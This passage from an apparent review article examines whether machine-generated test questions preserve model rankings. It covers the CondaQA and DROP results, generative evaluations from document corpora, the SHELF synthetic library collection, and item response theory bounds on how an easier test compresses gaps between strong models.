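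Familiar phrasing could also help models, because they may find text in their own style easier to process. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a large gap between how well model judges assess synthetic and real student reasoning, and notes that the judges are more familiar with the style and mistakes of machine-written answers. Gill and colleagues did not test whether this applies to questions. They found that human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and generated ones 18, but length alone is a poor explanation for the lower difficulty, since other generated tests became easier as their questions grew longer.

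The generator may also avoid rare cases. Crowd workers often interpreted the guidelines loosely and added details of their own, while GPT-4 Turbo followed them closely. The study did not compare the variety or coverage of the two versions. Gill and colleagues add that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions more valid and easier. For DROP, the missing BiDAF filter may also have made the questions easier, because crowd workers had to keep trying until they found a question that BiDAF answered incorrectly, and GPT-4 Turbo did not have to.

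### Do generated tests keep the ranking?

Gill and colleagues warn that generated tests cannot reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. Their CondaQA results support this, but their DROP results do not. The DROP scores in the table give a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two versions despite the 20-point gap, and only Claude and Gemini swap places.

The correlation for CondaQA accuracy is −0.18. Only three questions separate the first and last of the seven models on the generated version, so much of the reordering could be chance. On the sets of four passages, the ranking almost exactly reverses (−0.97), but this depends on the format of the test. When the researchers repeated the test with five models and asked about each passage in a separate conversation, the correlation for those five changed from −0.92 to 0.62.

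Majurski and Matuszek (2025) are more optimistic in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Their generators split a document into sections, listed the topics in each and wrote one question per topic, with an answer and a justification. The researchers applied this method to passages from 12 question-answering datasets and compared 13 models' scores on the generated and human-written questions. With questions pooled from five generators, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones.

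One likely reason for the disagreement with Gill and colleagues is that Majurski and Matuszek's models answered without seeing the passage. The difficulty then depends largely on whether a model knows a fact, and a generator can preserve a fact more easily than a chain of reasoning. The 13 models also differed widely in ability, and a language model had reworded the human questions and written most of the wrong options, which made the two tests more alike. The use of real documents cannot explain the disagreement, because Gill and colleagues worked from real passages too.

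The method also worked on a harder benchmark. Questions generated from textbooks ranked models much as the corresponding parts of MMLU-Pro did, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the researchers found 111 of the 120 questions they checked fully correct. But correct answers did not guarantee a useful test. GPT-4.1-mini put so much detail into its questions that every model scored close to 100%, and the rank correlation fell to 0.75.

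#### A test of the claim in library subjects

Bommarito tested the claim about rankings with SHELF, the collection of machine-written library documents from September 2026. For each of its 20,367 newest documents, a program created a specification by choosing the subject, genre, topics, audience, style, region and length independently of one another. This produced odd combinations such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. The specification supplied the labels, and a model wrote the document from what was in effect a label-conditioned prompt. Automatic checks rejected refusals, near-duplicates and documents that missed their topics, but no cataloguer reviewed the labels.

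SHELF is much easier to classify than real text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an F1 of 0.88 when trained and tested on SHELF, compared with 0.51 on Project Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on catalogue records. Models still ranked similarly on SHELF and the two human-written collections. The table gives the rank correlations for 24 or 25 models on four tasks involving subject labels.

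| Task | Gutenberg | Catalogue records |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a subject | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Finding documents on the same subject | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Grouping documents by subject | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Judging whether two documents share a subject | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Bommarito had set a minimum correlation of 0.6 before running the last three tasks. The four rows overlap heavily in labels, documents and models. The 95% intervals for assigning a subject are wide (0.61 to 0.98 and 0.43 to 0.96). The two human-written collections agreed more closely with each other (0.96). Excluding the three weakest models reduced the lowest correlation in the table from 0.77 to 0.66, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.93.

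### When an easier test stops separating strong models

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains how a test can become easier without changing the ranking. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A more able model has a higher P at every difficulty, so making all the items easier preserves the models' expected order. But it changes the gap between them, as the table shows for two invented pairs.

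| Pair of models | Hard items (b = 2.5) | Easy items (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 3 and 2) | 62% and 38% | 98% and 95% |
| Weak (θ = 0 and −1) | 8% and 3% | 73% and 50% |

The easy test separates the weak models well but separates the strong ones by only 3 points. If each model answers its own random sample, it takes about 280 easy items per model for the gap between the two strong models to exceed its margin of error, compared with about 30 hard items. SHELF's top twelve results for assigning a subject lie within 0.046 of one another, which suggests that it also compresses the differences between strong models.

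Real models do not always keep the same order at every difficulty. One may be better at easy questions and another at hard ones, and then an easier test can reverse the ranking. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on how far this can go. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, let W be the average distance that items must move to turn one test's mix of difficulties into the other's. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. Then

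change in the gap between the models' scores ≤ L × W.

Suppose a generated test is easier by 0.2 on this scale and L is 0.3. The gap can then change by at most 0.06 (6 points), so a lead of 8 points on the human test would remain, but a lead of 4 points might disappear or reverse.

Sun, Yu and colleagues also show that a test with no items in some range of difficulty can completely miss an improvement confined to that range, however often evaluators repeat the test. Adding hard items helps only if strong models answer them correctly more often than weak ones do. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that this property is separate from difficulty. Majurski and Matuszek say their method is not yet suitable for evaluating the most capable models.
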